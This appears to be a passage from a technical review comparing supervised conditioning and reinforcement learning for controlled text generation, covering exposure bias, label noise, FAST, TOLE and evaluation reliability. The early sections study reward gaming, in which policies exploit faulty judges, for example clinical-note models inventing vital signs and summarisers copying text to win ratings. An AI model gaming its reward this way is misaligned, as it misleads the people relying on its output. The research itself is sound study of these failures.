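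They then corrected the judge with 256 labelled answers. When they sampled these from the starting model, nearly all were correct, so they learned little about the judge's fault. The error rate after optimisation was still above 33%. They also tried sampling from the model as it would be after optimisation against the faulty judge, with extra weight on its less probable answers. Half of these answers were wrong, and the final error rate was 2.1%.

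The difference is this large partly because, in this design, each label corrected the judge on only one answer to one question. A real classifier would generalise from a few labelled mistakes to similar ones.

A more realistic test gave a similar result. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge rewarded completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another model rewrote the judge's criteria after seeing just eight labelled notes:

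| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after correction with the starting model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after correction with notes chosen by the new method | 1.0% | 0.658 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, not doctors, scored the quality of the texts. The new method prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. Dandapanthula and colleagues also labelled the optimised model's texts without the extra weighting, and found the weighting necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad text by different amounts.

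Developers can also retrain the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into n rounds adds k × d × log n to the true reward, where k is a constant, if their constants stay the same across rounds and the distances add up. By this estimate, a hundred rounds add only twice as much reward as ten, while labelling may cost ten times as much.

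Ziegler and colleagues compared two policies, one whose reward model was retrained repeatedly and one whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's texts. Labellers split 50 to 50 between them on positive sentiment, but for summaries they preferred the policy with the retrained reward model in about two thirds of cases.

That policy had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries came word for word from the source, yet labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy, and each round of retraining would have taught the reward model to favour copying.

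## How do errors enter and accumulate in supervised conditioning?

Supervised conditioning is much less prone to reward gaming, but it has errors of its own. Some arise during generation, when the model must continue text unlike anything in its training data. Others come from the training data. The input may reveal the attribute, a classifier may mislabel texts, and the texts never cover every value or combination a user might request.

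### A sentence that runs past its length

Suppose a user requests words=8 from a model that learned from reviews such as "The bread was stale and cost too much". After "The bread", the model samples "which", a word to which it gave a small probability. It can still meet the request, since "The bread, which came late, was stale today" also has eight words. But after "The bread, which came late, was stale", only one word remains, and the model writes "and". The sentence now has eight words but can't end there.

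In the training data, every text labelled words=8 stopped after its eighth word. The model was never trained to predict a ninth word under that label, so its prediction there may not be sensible. If a generated text runs past eight words, it may end with "cold" or continue with "cold, and the butter was too hard to spread". Each extra word takes the text further from the training data.

During training, the words before each prediction come from a real text, while during generation they come from the model. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. The training loss can't reveal the problem because it measures predictions only after real text.

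### How fast errors can grow

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, for example by steering a car the way a human driver did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two ways of training the copier. Let ε be its chance of a mistake at each step, T the number of steps, and 1 the highest possible cost of a step. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

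T² × ε, if ε is the error rate in situations the expert gets into

u × T × ε, if ε is the error rate in situations the copier itself gets into

The first bound has T² because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps. In the second bound, u is the most one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the bounds are 10 and 0.1.

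These are upper limits. For a particularly bad kind of sequence, Ross and colleagues cite an exact formula, which gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same values. An example is a text that should alternate between A and B, written by a model that always writes the opposite of the last letter. One slip makes that letter and every later one wrong until a second slip. About nine in ten of these texts would have no mistakes, and the rest would average about fifty each.

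The second bound is an improvement only if mistakes can be repaired, because u can be as large as T. In a 100-word text, a good writer can make up for three extra words near the start by shortening the rest, but three extra words at word 99 make the text too long. The writer can add a missing keyword anywhere before the end. The second bound also assumes that the copier achieves the low error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which may be odd. This is harder than achieving it in the expert's situations.

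More recent theory gives tighter error bounds for supervised training. The T² bound uses only the share of steps that are wrong, whereas cross-entropy, summed over the tokens, is the negative log-probability of the whole text. A low enough total therefore means that the model's complete texts are distributed much like the training texts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error then need not grow with length. The result requires that the total score has a fixed range, that the set of candidate models is not too complex, and that one of these models matches the expert exactly.

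A language model probably fails the last condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no candidate matches the target, cross-entropy may select a model whose error grows with length, even though a candidate with a small error exists. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness, including those that train a learner to imitate an expert in situations the learner itself reaches. Exposure bias should therefore matter most when a small model has to learn a complicated target. Dymetman's three-symbol policy, which had no access to its first symbol when it wrote the last, is an extreme case.

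### Do errors grow in practice?

Ranzato and colleagues tested a remedy called MIXER on small recurrent networks. They first trained a network with cross-entropy, then used reinforcement learning for the last two or three words of each text and gradually extended it backwards to cover the whole text. The reward was the output's overlap with a human-written text, measured by BLEU or ROUGE. Reinforcement learning never worked when the network started from random weights.

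They also tested an older method, Data as Demonstrator, which sometimes replaces the preceding word of the real text with the model's own word but still trains the model to predict the real text's next word. This can teach the model mistakes. If the real text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again.

| Task and measure | Cross-entropy | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
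|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER trains on the model's own words and also optimises the test score. Data as Demonstrator does only the first, and it achieves most of MIXER's gain in translation, about a quarter of it in captions and none in headlines. MIXER's advantage also depended on the reward. When it trained for ROUGE on the headline task, it scored 5.80 BLEU, below the 8.16 of plain cross-entropy. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from optimising the test score, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm exposure bias does.

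Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured this accumulation directly in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one up to a total of 512 tokens. At each step they compared its predictions with those of an expert, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, once after real text and once after the small model's own text. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the text's length.

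The measured accumulation was modest. With ordinary sampling, the total error was 39% higher than it would have been without accumulation. Always choosing the most probable token raised the excess to 61%, and a more random form of sampling lowered it to 25%. In the worst case allowed by the T² bound, a continuation of 460 tokens would have 460 times the error it would have without accumulation, whereas Arora and colleagues measured 1.25 to 1.7 times across all their methods. The expert was itself a language model, and its predictions after strange text may be poor.

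They also found that perplexity, the usual test of a language model, correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error after real text, but only weakly (0.40) with the average error after the model's own text. A developer who watches only perplexity could therefore miss errors accumulating.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had found much less accumulation of error. A transformer wrote 20 words after either a real passage or one it had generated itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of its own passages should be worse, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer. They were only about 1% worse, and the gap didn't widen as the passages grew from 20 to 60 words. Human raters' quality scores differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 5. Even after a passage of shuffled words, the model gradually returned to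 normal prose.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. He and colleagues mostly used ordinary sampling and much shorter texts, where Arora and colleagues would also expect little error to accumulate. He and colleagues also judged the next 20 words, while Arora and colleagues added up the error over the whole continuation.

This difference matters a great deal for attribute control. A model can recover its style after a clumsy phrase, but the words it has already written still count towards the length. Its text may read well and still be thirty words too long, which the test by He and colleagues would not detect. To meet the target, the model also has to detect when it is running short or long and adjust the rest of the text.

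### Counting errors in larger models

Studies of newer models suggest that they often don't compensate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum by looking up a number in a list each turn and adding it to the total. They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured whether the model handled turn 100 correctly. They scored only the new step, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't automatically make the answer wrong.

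With a correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse as the history contained more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this apparent advantage of reinforcement learning. The training may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have been protected because they worked out each turn afresh without consulting their old answers. Deleting the old turns also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation.

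Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied a task closer to counting words. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed up to 400 records and numbered each answer. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval changed one number to 10 more than the true value, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message stated the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number, typically after one step.

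Irrelevant text before each record also broke the counter in all 20 runs, while the model's handling of the individual records changed much less. A model writing prose arguably has a harder task, since it must track the word count without writing it down. The experiment covers only one small model, but it suggests keeping the count outside the model, where it stays correct however far the text drifts. Kikuchi and colleagues had already tried this in 2016, when they gave one of their networks the remaining length before every word.

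### LingGen's claim about cross-entropy

Elgaar and Amiri argue that cross-entropy limits the accumulation of errors because training the model to predict the next word reduces the mismatch between training and test conditions. They cite Ranzato and colleagues, who argue the opposite and, in a comparison of four training methods, mark only cross-entropy as failing to avoid exposure bias. The model does predict the next word in both training and use, but the mismatch is in the preceding words, and cross-entropy training does not reduce it.

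Foster and colleagues' theorem would be a better defence, since it shows that training with cross-entropy can keep errors from accumulating if the model can match its target. A network with 350 million parameters is unlikely to match millions of varied texts under forty attributes, so Rohatgi and colleagues' less favourable result probably applies.

LingGen misses the target word count by an average of 1.76 words, which shows that little error builds up within 100 tokens, but not that cross-entropy is the reason. Elgaar and Amiri also fine-tuned two rival systems on the same base model, presumably with the same loss, and these missed by 8.44 and 17.04 words. LingGen's way of feeding in the attributes is therefore a more likely explanation. To test the claim about accumulation, they would have to compare losses, or at least show how the error changes with length.

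### When the article decides the headline's length

A model can also miss its target without any drift, because it relies on the input instead of the control code. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with about 89,000 news articles and their headlines. The control code was "short" or "long", with the boundary at 55 characters. A classifier that saw only the article could predict the headline's category 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and certain topics and news outlets also helped predict headline length.

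The control code always matches the headline's length in the training data, so an ideal model would decide the length from the code alone. But when the article already suggests a long headline, the code "long" adds little information, and using it barely lowers the loss. Only examples where the article and the code suggest different lengths force the model to follow the code, and these are a minority.

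Chai and colleagues trained BART, a small model for rewriting text, in the usual way and requested both lengths for every test article. The result was correct 89.6% of the time when the requested length matched the original headline's, and 64.1% of the time when it didn't. A test that took its requests from the original texts would have measured only the 89.6%.

They tried two fixes. The first repeats unusual examples more often. A classifier estimates how probable the headline's length is given the article, and the example's weight is 1 divided by that probability. If an article looks 80% likely to have a long headline, a long one gets a weight of 1.25 and a short one gets 5.

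The second cure, which gives *FAST* its name (feedback aware self-training), creates the missing examples:

1. Train a model with control codes as usual.
2. For each input, have it write a text for every code except the one that the original text already has.
3. Measure the results and discard those that don't match their code.
4. Add the rest to the original data and train again.

Chai and colleagues tested both cures on headlines and on two tasks with nine categories each. In one, the model wrote the next sentence of a summary of peer reviews, with a requested purpose such as praise or criticism. In the other, it wrote search advertisements with a requested type of appeal, such as price or location. The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested attribute:

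| | Control codes only | Reweighting | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline length | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Purpose of a review sentence | 76.5 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Type of advertisement | 68.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |

FAST helped on every task without making the texts less similar to human-written ones. Reweighting barely improved control and slightly lowered that similarity, perhaps because the model memorised the repeated examples. In a smaller experiment on 10,000 headlines with no repeats, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.9% to 74.2% with no measurable loss of similarity.

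The filter in step 3 discarded between 25% and 40% of the new texts, and without it accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points. For headlines, the unfiltered method reached 73% accuracy, which was worse than making no correction.

The result for headlines is the most reliable, because the texts were both filtered and graded by character count. Advertisements were filtered and graded by a classifier, and human judges found a smaller gain, from 52.1% to 58.4%. Even for headlines, more than one in six of FAST's outputs missed the requested length, although length had only two possible values.

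### Wrong labels

Those human judgements also show the effect of imperfect labels. The training advertisements had been labelled by a classifier whose F1 score on a separate test was only 70%. When this classifier judged the output, the model without a cure followed 68.1% of requests, 16 points more than when people judged it. With FAST the gap grew to 22 points. The model had probably learned to reproduce the classifier's labelling, including its mistakes, though people may also disagree about what counts as a "benefit", for example.

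Wrong labels do more damage when the attribute is rare. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels 90% of positive texts and 90% of negative ones. If half of the training texts are positive, 90% of those labelled "positive" really are. If only one text in ten is positive, correct and mistaken "positive" labels each make up 9% of all texts. A model that learned this data perfectly would answer half of all requests for a positive text with a negative one. More data labelled the same way would not help, but a developer could keep only the texts labelled with the highest confidence, if the classifier's confidence is reliable.

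Chai and colleagues repeated FAST with much simpler classifiers in the filter, which lowered the classifiers' F1 scores from 79% to 66% for review sentences and from 70% to 58% for advertisements. Control accuracy fell by only 1 point for the reviews and 4 for the advertisements. However, the original training labels stayed the same, so the result shows only that the filter can be crude. Reweighting is riskier when labels are wrong, because a mislabelled text often looks like a rare combination of input and attribute, and the method then repeats it more often.

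### Requests that the data can't answer

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a form of supervised conditioning called return-conditioned supervised learning. They label recorded behaviour with the total reward it received, train a model to imitate the behaviour given that reward, and then ask it for behaviour with a high reward. *RvS* (2021) treats this as one case of a wider family of methods where the label can be any outcome.

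*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the ideal result of this training with Bayes' rule. For text, the formula becomes

p(next token | text so far, a) = p(next token | text so far) × p(a | text so far, next token) / p(a | text so far)

The denominator is the share of training texts with this beginning that turned out to have the value a. If no such text exists, the formula divides zero by zero, and the data does not determine what the model should write. What it writes then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

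Several failures occur when the denominator is zero or tiny. LingGen trained on texts of at most 100 tokens, so the denominator for a 200-word request is zero from the first token. For the sentence about the bread, it reached zero at the ninth word, because an eight-word text has no ninth word. When the denominator is tiny, the target exists but the model has few examples to learn it from. One category in the review task, for example, had only 24 training sentences.

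When users can set many attributes, some requests will combine them in ways the model never saw in training. With ten possible ranges for each, seven attributes have ten million combinations, more than LingGen's 6.8 million training texts. For an unseen combination, the model has to rely on what it learned about each attribute separately. This can work fairly well. Ficler and Goldberg's model, for example, wrote personal sentences about the plot without having seen any. But they removed only one combination of two simple attributes from the training data, so their result is weak evidence about requests with dozens of exact values.

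Some combinations are rare because they don't suit the text. Chai and colleagues note that a sentence about the authors' rebuttal doesn't fit every summary of peer reviews, and that a model forced to write one may make things up. In such cases, creating the missing examples, as FAST does, would teach the model to invent facts.

Conditioning on a reward has a further problem when luck affects the reward. Suppose a plain answer always gets a 7, while a joke gets a 9 from 30% of raters and a 2 from the rest, an average of 4.1. Only jokes earn a 9, so a model asked for a 9 writes a joke and usually gets a 2. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) cites a paper whose title states that a method of this kind "can diverge in stochastic environments". The problem affects ratings from people who disagree, but not word counts or keywords, because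 the same text always gets the same count.

### Which errors does on-policy training remove?

On-policy reinforcement learning removes exposure bias in the strict sense, because the policy trains on continuations of its own text. The overlong sentence about bread earns a higher reward if it stops at nine words than if it stops at seventeen, so the policy gets practice at limiting an error it has already made.

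Supervised training on a model's own text doesn't necessarily give it practice in recovering from errors. FAST discards the failed sentence. If the model wrote seventeen words when asked for eight, SteerLM's last step would relabel the sentence as words=17, which makes it a correct example but teaches the model nothing about how to recover when it is missing an eight-word target.

If the developer draws each request at random, independently of the input, this also removes the link between input and attribute from the training signal. A policy that gives long articles long headlines whatever the request would then lose reward half the time. The random requests can include rare combinations and extreme values, as long as the policy sometimes comes close to meeting them. Training doesn't ensure that the policy can meet requests for values outside the training range.

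Reinforcement learning also handles random noise in the ratings better. It compares average rewards, so the plain answer, which consistently gets a 7, beats the joke, which averages 4.1. This works only if the noise differs from one rating to the next. A fixed classifier that overrates a certain text does so every time, so averaging doesn't help, and reinforcement learning amplifies the error, as in Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment.

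## Which approach controls sentiment better, and can the measurements be trusted?

Sentiment classifiers usually give higher scores to text from models trained by reinforcement learning than to text from models trained by supervised conditioning, sometimes by a wide margin. Human raters find a much smaller difference. The experiments also differ in their data, amount of training and choice of classifier, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

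### TOLE's reward for each token

Under GRPO, all the tokens of a text share one advantage, so a hotel review that goes wrong at "inedible" also makes "lovely" less probable. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, addressed this with a method called TOLE. It rewards each token for how much it changes a classifier's estimate:

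r(yᵢ) = f( p(c | y₁, …, yᵢ) − p(c | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

Here c is the requested sentiment and f is the sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5, positive numbers to values between 0.5 and 1, and negative numbers to values between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the classifier's probability of "positive" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at "lovely" and to 0.95 at "kind", then falls to 0.4 at "inedible". The rewards for the three words are 0.60, 0.51 and 0.37.

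The idea comes from Bayes' rule. An ideal supervised model multiplies each token's ordinary probability by p(c | y₁, …, yᵢ) / p(c | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). TOLE starts from the same target. Methods such as FUDGE, which adjust token probabilities during generation, leave out the denominator because it is the same for every candidate token. Li and colleagues keep it because dividing by it shows how much each token contributed. If a text is already certain to be positive, another cheerful word contributes nothing, even though the classifier's score is high.

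TOLE's reward only approximates this formula because it uses a difference where the formula has a ratio. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it but adds almost nothing to a token's reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds more, even though the ratio is much smaller. If the reward were the logarithm of the ratio, the token rewards would sum to log p(c | y) minus a constant, and with β = 1 the best policy would be the conditional distribution itself.

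The classifier also has to evaluate unfinished sentences, so in principle it should be trained on the beginnings of texts as well as whole ones. Li and colleagues tried this and found no clear benefit.

To obscure small differences between rewards, TOLE adds random noise to them before each update. It divides the range of recent token rewards into a few intervals at the quantiles and keeps each noisy reward within its original interval. The noise can therefore change the order of rewards within an interval, but not between intervals. For example, the policy can learn that 0.9 is better than 0.5, but is unlikely to learn that 0.93 is better than 0.91.

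Blurring the classifier's scores with noise and intervals should make it harder for the policy to exploit small quirks of the classifier. Without the blurring, both accuracy and diversity fell during training. With noise but no intervals, the results were sensitive to the noise strength. Varying the number of intervals from three to nine hardly affected the final accuracy.

Blurring makes a reward more like the coarse labels of supervised conditioning. In the earlier example, a rare flawed text scored 1.0 and ordinary positive texts scored 0.9, and reinforcement learning amplified the difference. If both scores fell into the top interval, the noise would mostly hide that difference. Blurring cannot correct a classifier that puts bad texts in the top interval and good ones in the bottom.

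### Turning a negative opening positive

Li and colleagues tested TOLE on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 openings from web pages. They called an opening negative if a smaller GPT-2 tended to continue it negatively, and likewise for positive and neutral ones. Each method then had to continue the openings with a requested sentiment, and a classifier counted the successes, shown here in per cent:

| Method | Negative to positive | Neutral to positive | Positive to negative | Neutral to negative | Perplexity |
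|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 40.88 | 78.08 | 49.28 | 73.20 | 39.55 |
| DisCup | 49.92 | 91.58 | 60.80 | 90.64 | 40.46 |
| PPO | 43.13 | 94.10 | 68.12 | 94.95 | 18.34 |
| Quark | 47.32 | 95.50 | 70.50 | 96.65 | 16.92 |
| TOLE | 69.36 | 97.16 | 72.81 | 98.02 | 17.05 |

Prompt tuning is the method in the table closest to supervised conditioning. It freezes the language model and uses texts with the desired sentiment to train a few vectors placed before the input, so the vectors work like a control code. DisCup trains similar vectors but uses a classifier to re-rank the candidate tokens. Quark trains the model on its own texts labelled with their rewards, so it combines the two approaches. Only PPO and TOLE are reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense.

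On negative openings, PPO beat prompt tuning by only two percentage points and scored below DisCup. On the other three tasks, it beat prompt tuning by 16 to 22 points. TOLE beat prompt tuning by at least 19 points on all four tasks, and by 28 on negative openings. The choice of reinforcement learning method therefore mattered as much as the choice between the two approaches. The neutral openings don't distinguish the stronger methods well, because most of those methods score above 90%.

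PPO and Quark updated the whole model, while prompt tuning, DisCup and TOLE trained only a tiny fraction of its parameters, so PPO's lead over prompt tuning is hard to interpret. TOLE and prompt tuning are better matched, but prompt tuning seems to have been a weak baseline. It scored 63.08 on a measure of overlap with the training texts, compared with 2.61 for TOLE and 3.72 for DisCup. A supervised model that had memorised less might have followed requests better.

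The classifier used for testing is a bigger problem. It was trained on SST-2, while TOLE's reward came from a classifier trained on SST-5. Both datasets consist of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with two grades of sentiment in SST-2 and five in SST-5. The two classifiers therefore probably share some mistakes. If so, a policy that learned to exploit those mistakes for reward would also score well on the test, and readers could not detect this from the table.

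Li and colleagues also had five students rate continuations of a hundred openings, half neutral and half of the opposite sentiment, from 0 to 10:

| Method | Right sentiment | On topic | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 7.6 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Quark | 8.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| TOLE | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

GeDi uses a second language model, trained on control codes, to adjust token probabilities during generation. Averaged over the four tasks, TOLE scored 84% on the test classifier and prompt tuning scored 60%. The students' ratings of the two differed by only 0.6 points on sentiment and by 1.3 points on staying on topic. A yes-or-no classification and a ten-point rating are not directly comparable, but a reader would probably notice the difference in topic before the difference in sentiment. The students did not rate PPO or DisCup, so the experiment provides no human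 comparison of plain PPO with supervised training.

A second experiment tested how well the methods avoided toxic text, using a more independent judge, the outside service Perspective API. For 52.0% of the openings, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic. Prompt tuning lowered this to 36.0%, PPO to 13.0%, DisCup to 11.5% and TOLE to 10.5%. Reinforcement learning again did much better than prompt tuning, but DisCup did about as well without a full reinforcement learning loop.

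### Labels or reward weights from the start of training

Supervised conditioning looks stronger when both approaches have to learn from existing texts. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, or write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. A classifier measured toxicity, rules combined with a trained model detected personal information, and a fixed program checked the code.

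They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score. At the time of use, the developer requests "good". Korbak and colleagues found that marking every sentence worked much better than marking whole documents.
- Filtering discards the documents with the worst average scores.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scoring passages.
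- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each passage's contribution to training by exp(R / β).
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a predicted reward.

The last two are forms of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of examples. They weight existing texts by exp(R / β), the same factor that turned the reference model into the best policy under a KL penalty.

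Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was also the only method that gave one of the best available trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering beat it on code style, but harmed general ability more on two of the tasks. The reward-weighted methods improved behaviour only slightly and harmed general ability considerably. A very small β should make reward weighting behave much like filtering, so its poor results may partly reflect the settings.

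Conditional training was not the best of the five methods at solving programming problems. Unlikelihood training resisted hostile prompts better on the toxicity task, though it did worst on the personal information task. Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied, but variety did not collapse.

Conditional training also worked better when it started earlier. Its score on personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 when it ran from the beginning of training, 0.0018 when it covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. A developer who adds sentiment labels only in a short fine-tuning stage may therefore get weaker control than the method can provide.

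Korbak and colleagues graded the samples with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. If the toxicity classifier missed some kinds of toxic text, every method that used it would have scored better than it should have. They also measured only samples generated when the model was asked for "good" text, so the experiment shows that a label can suppress an unwanted property, but not that a user can both raise and lower it.

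Most importantly, none of the five methods learns from the model's own output. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They give no figures for this comparison, and a model this small may be a poor starting point for learning from its own attempts. The experiment is good evidence for conditioning over reward weighting on fixed data, but provides little evidence about PPO or GRPO.

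### Three classifiers, two winners

So far each study had its own prompts and its own judge. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve existing systems on shared data. They used four sets of openings, three random seeds and three classifiers per attribute, and cleaned up all the outputs in a standard way. These are the four best results for sentiment, as the percentage of texts with the requested one:

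| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 89.1 |

Prior CTG fine-tunes a small GPT-2 with learned prefixes. GeDi scores almost five points higher than Prior CTG when T5 classifies the sentiment of their texts, but eleven points lower when DeBERTa does. On the same texts, GeDi ranks third by the classifiers' average score and first by their majority vote.

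The classifiers' training data and origins help explain this. DistilBERT and T5 were trained on SST-2, as was the classifier that GeDi's developers used in their evaluation. DeBERTa was trained on Yelp reviews and came from Prior CTG's developers. GeDi and Prior CTG each rank first with the kind of classifier their developers used.

DeBERTa is also biased against labelling texts as positive. On a standard set of Yelp reviews, it recognised only 73% of the positive ones, while T5 recognised 97%. GeDi was weaker at positive texts than at negative ones, so this bias would lower its score. But Prior CTG's score hardly changed with DeBERTa, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

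DistilBERT, which also graded TOLE, labeled 90.5% of the Yelp reviews correctly. A difference of two or three points between systems is small compared with an error rate of nearly 10%, and it is even harder to trust if the classifier makes more errors on one system's style of writing.

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their sentiment or topic scores with the originally published ones, and five of theirs were lower. On one set of openings, the sentiment score for Prior CTG fell from 99.7% to 91.6%, and the score for BOLT, which adjusts token probabilities, fell from 80.1% to 64.9%. Three scores rose, including one from 49.1% to 76.5%. The old and new scores were only weakly correlated (0.31), and a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance with only eight pairs.

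DExperts, which combines a model of wanted text with a model of unwanted text, had the largest fall, from 95.4% in the original results to 50.5% in the rerun. A system that ignored the requests would score about 50%, since half of them were positive and half negative. Lorandi and Belz ran each developer's code as a black box, so a fault in the set-up is at least as likely as an inflated original result.

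Requests for two attributes lowered the scores further. Researchers often report the average of the separate success rates, which hides how often a text satisfies the whole request:

| System | Right sentiment | Right topic | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |

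(PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to steer each token.) The last column is close to the product of the two separate rates, which is what we would expect if success on one attribute were independent of success on the other. For sentiment and type of restaurant, TOLE's published average is 88.8%, from separate rates of 91.3% and 86.3%. If these were also independent, about 79% of its texts would satisfy both requests.

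The comparison includes no system trained by reinforcement learning against an attribute classifier. Llama 2's developers used reinforcement learning, but to make it a helpful assistant. Lorandi and Belz also used no human raters and selected most of the systems from a literature search in September 2023. Their finding that specialised systems beat prompted models is therefore weak evidence about the chat models of 2026. Their study is more useful for judging the measurements than for choosing between the two approaches.

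### Fluent according to whom?

Most studies of sentiment control also report a fluency score, usually the text's perplexity under a separate language model. But rare words, like bad grammar, raise perplexity, so "The archdeacon sneezed" gets a worse score than "The man sneezed", though both are good English.

SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, tries to correct for this:

SLOR = ( log p(S) − log u(S) ) / |S|

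Here p(S) is the language model's probability for the sentence S, u(S) is the product of its tokens' probabilities without context, and |S| is the sentence's length. A rare word such as "Archdeacon" lowers both p(S) and u(S), so its rarity largely cancels out. Higher values are better.

Perplexity and SLOR rank systems very differently. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, Falcon 40B, prompted without examples, ranked eleventh of thirteen by perplexity (1,911) but fifth by SLOR. Without the two large prompted models, the measures agreed almost perfectly. Perplexity from an older model may therefore be adequate for comparing versions of GPT-2 but misleading when the comparison includes a different kind of model.

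The low perplexities of PPO and TOLE may partly reflect how they were trained. Reinforcement learning starts from the policy's own texts and penalises drift, so its output stays typical of GPT-2, and a similar model would assign such text low perplexity. Prompt tuning imitates outside texts, which can raise perplexity even when they are well written. TOLE's perplexity of 17 was less than half of prompt tuning's, but the students rated TOLE's fluency only slightly higher, at 7.0 compared with 6.7.

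In the restaurant experiment, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on labelled reviews, because GPT-2 could not write on the required topics. TOLE's perplexity there was 38.6, worse than the 21.8 of a rival method based on supervised prompts. This supports the idea that TOLE's earlier advantage came from staying close to GPT-2, but only weakly, because the task was different.

Neither fluency measure reliably detects repetition. Researchers measure diversity with distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences that are different from one another. In the topic test, CTRL had the best perplexity and SLOR of all the systems, but its distinct-3 was 8.5%, so more than nine in ten of its three-word sequences were repeats. GeDi's distinct-3 was 89.1%. Distinct-n can't detect nonsense, since random words would score close to 100%. It also tends to fall as researchers pool more texts, so values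 from different studies are rarely comparable.

### Newer tests of style and sentiment

The closest recent comparison concerns writing skill, which, like sentiment, needs a learned measure. *SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) trains models to write school essays that deserve particular marks for content, organisation, word choice and other traits. It first fine-tunes them on real essays, each preceded by its human marks. It then continues training with GRPO, rewarding essays more the closer their marks from an automatic marker are to those requested.

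Agreement between requested and awarded marks is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.474 after supervised conditioning and 0.618 after GRPO. A newer 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.428 to 0.674. Given written marking criteria and five sample essays in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored up to 0.577 without task-specific training, higher than either model with supervised conditioning alone.

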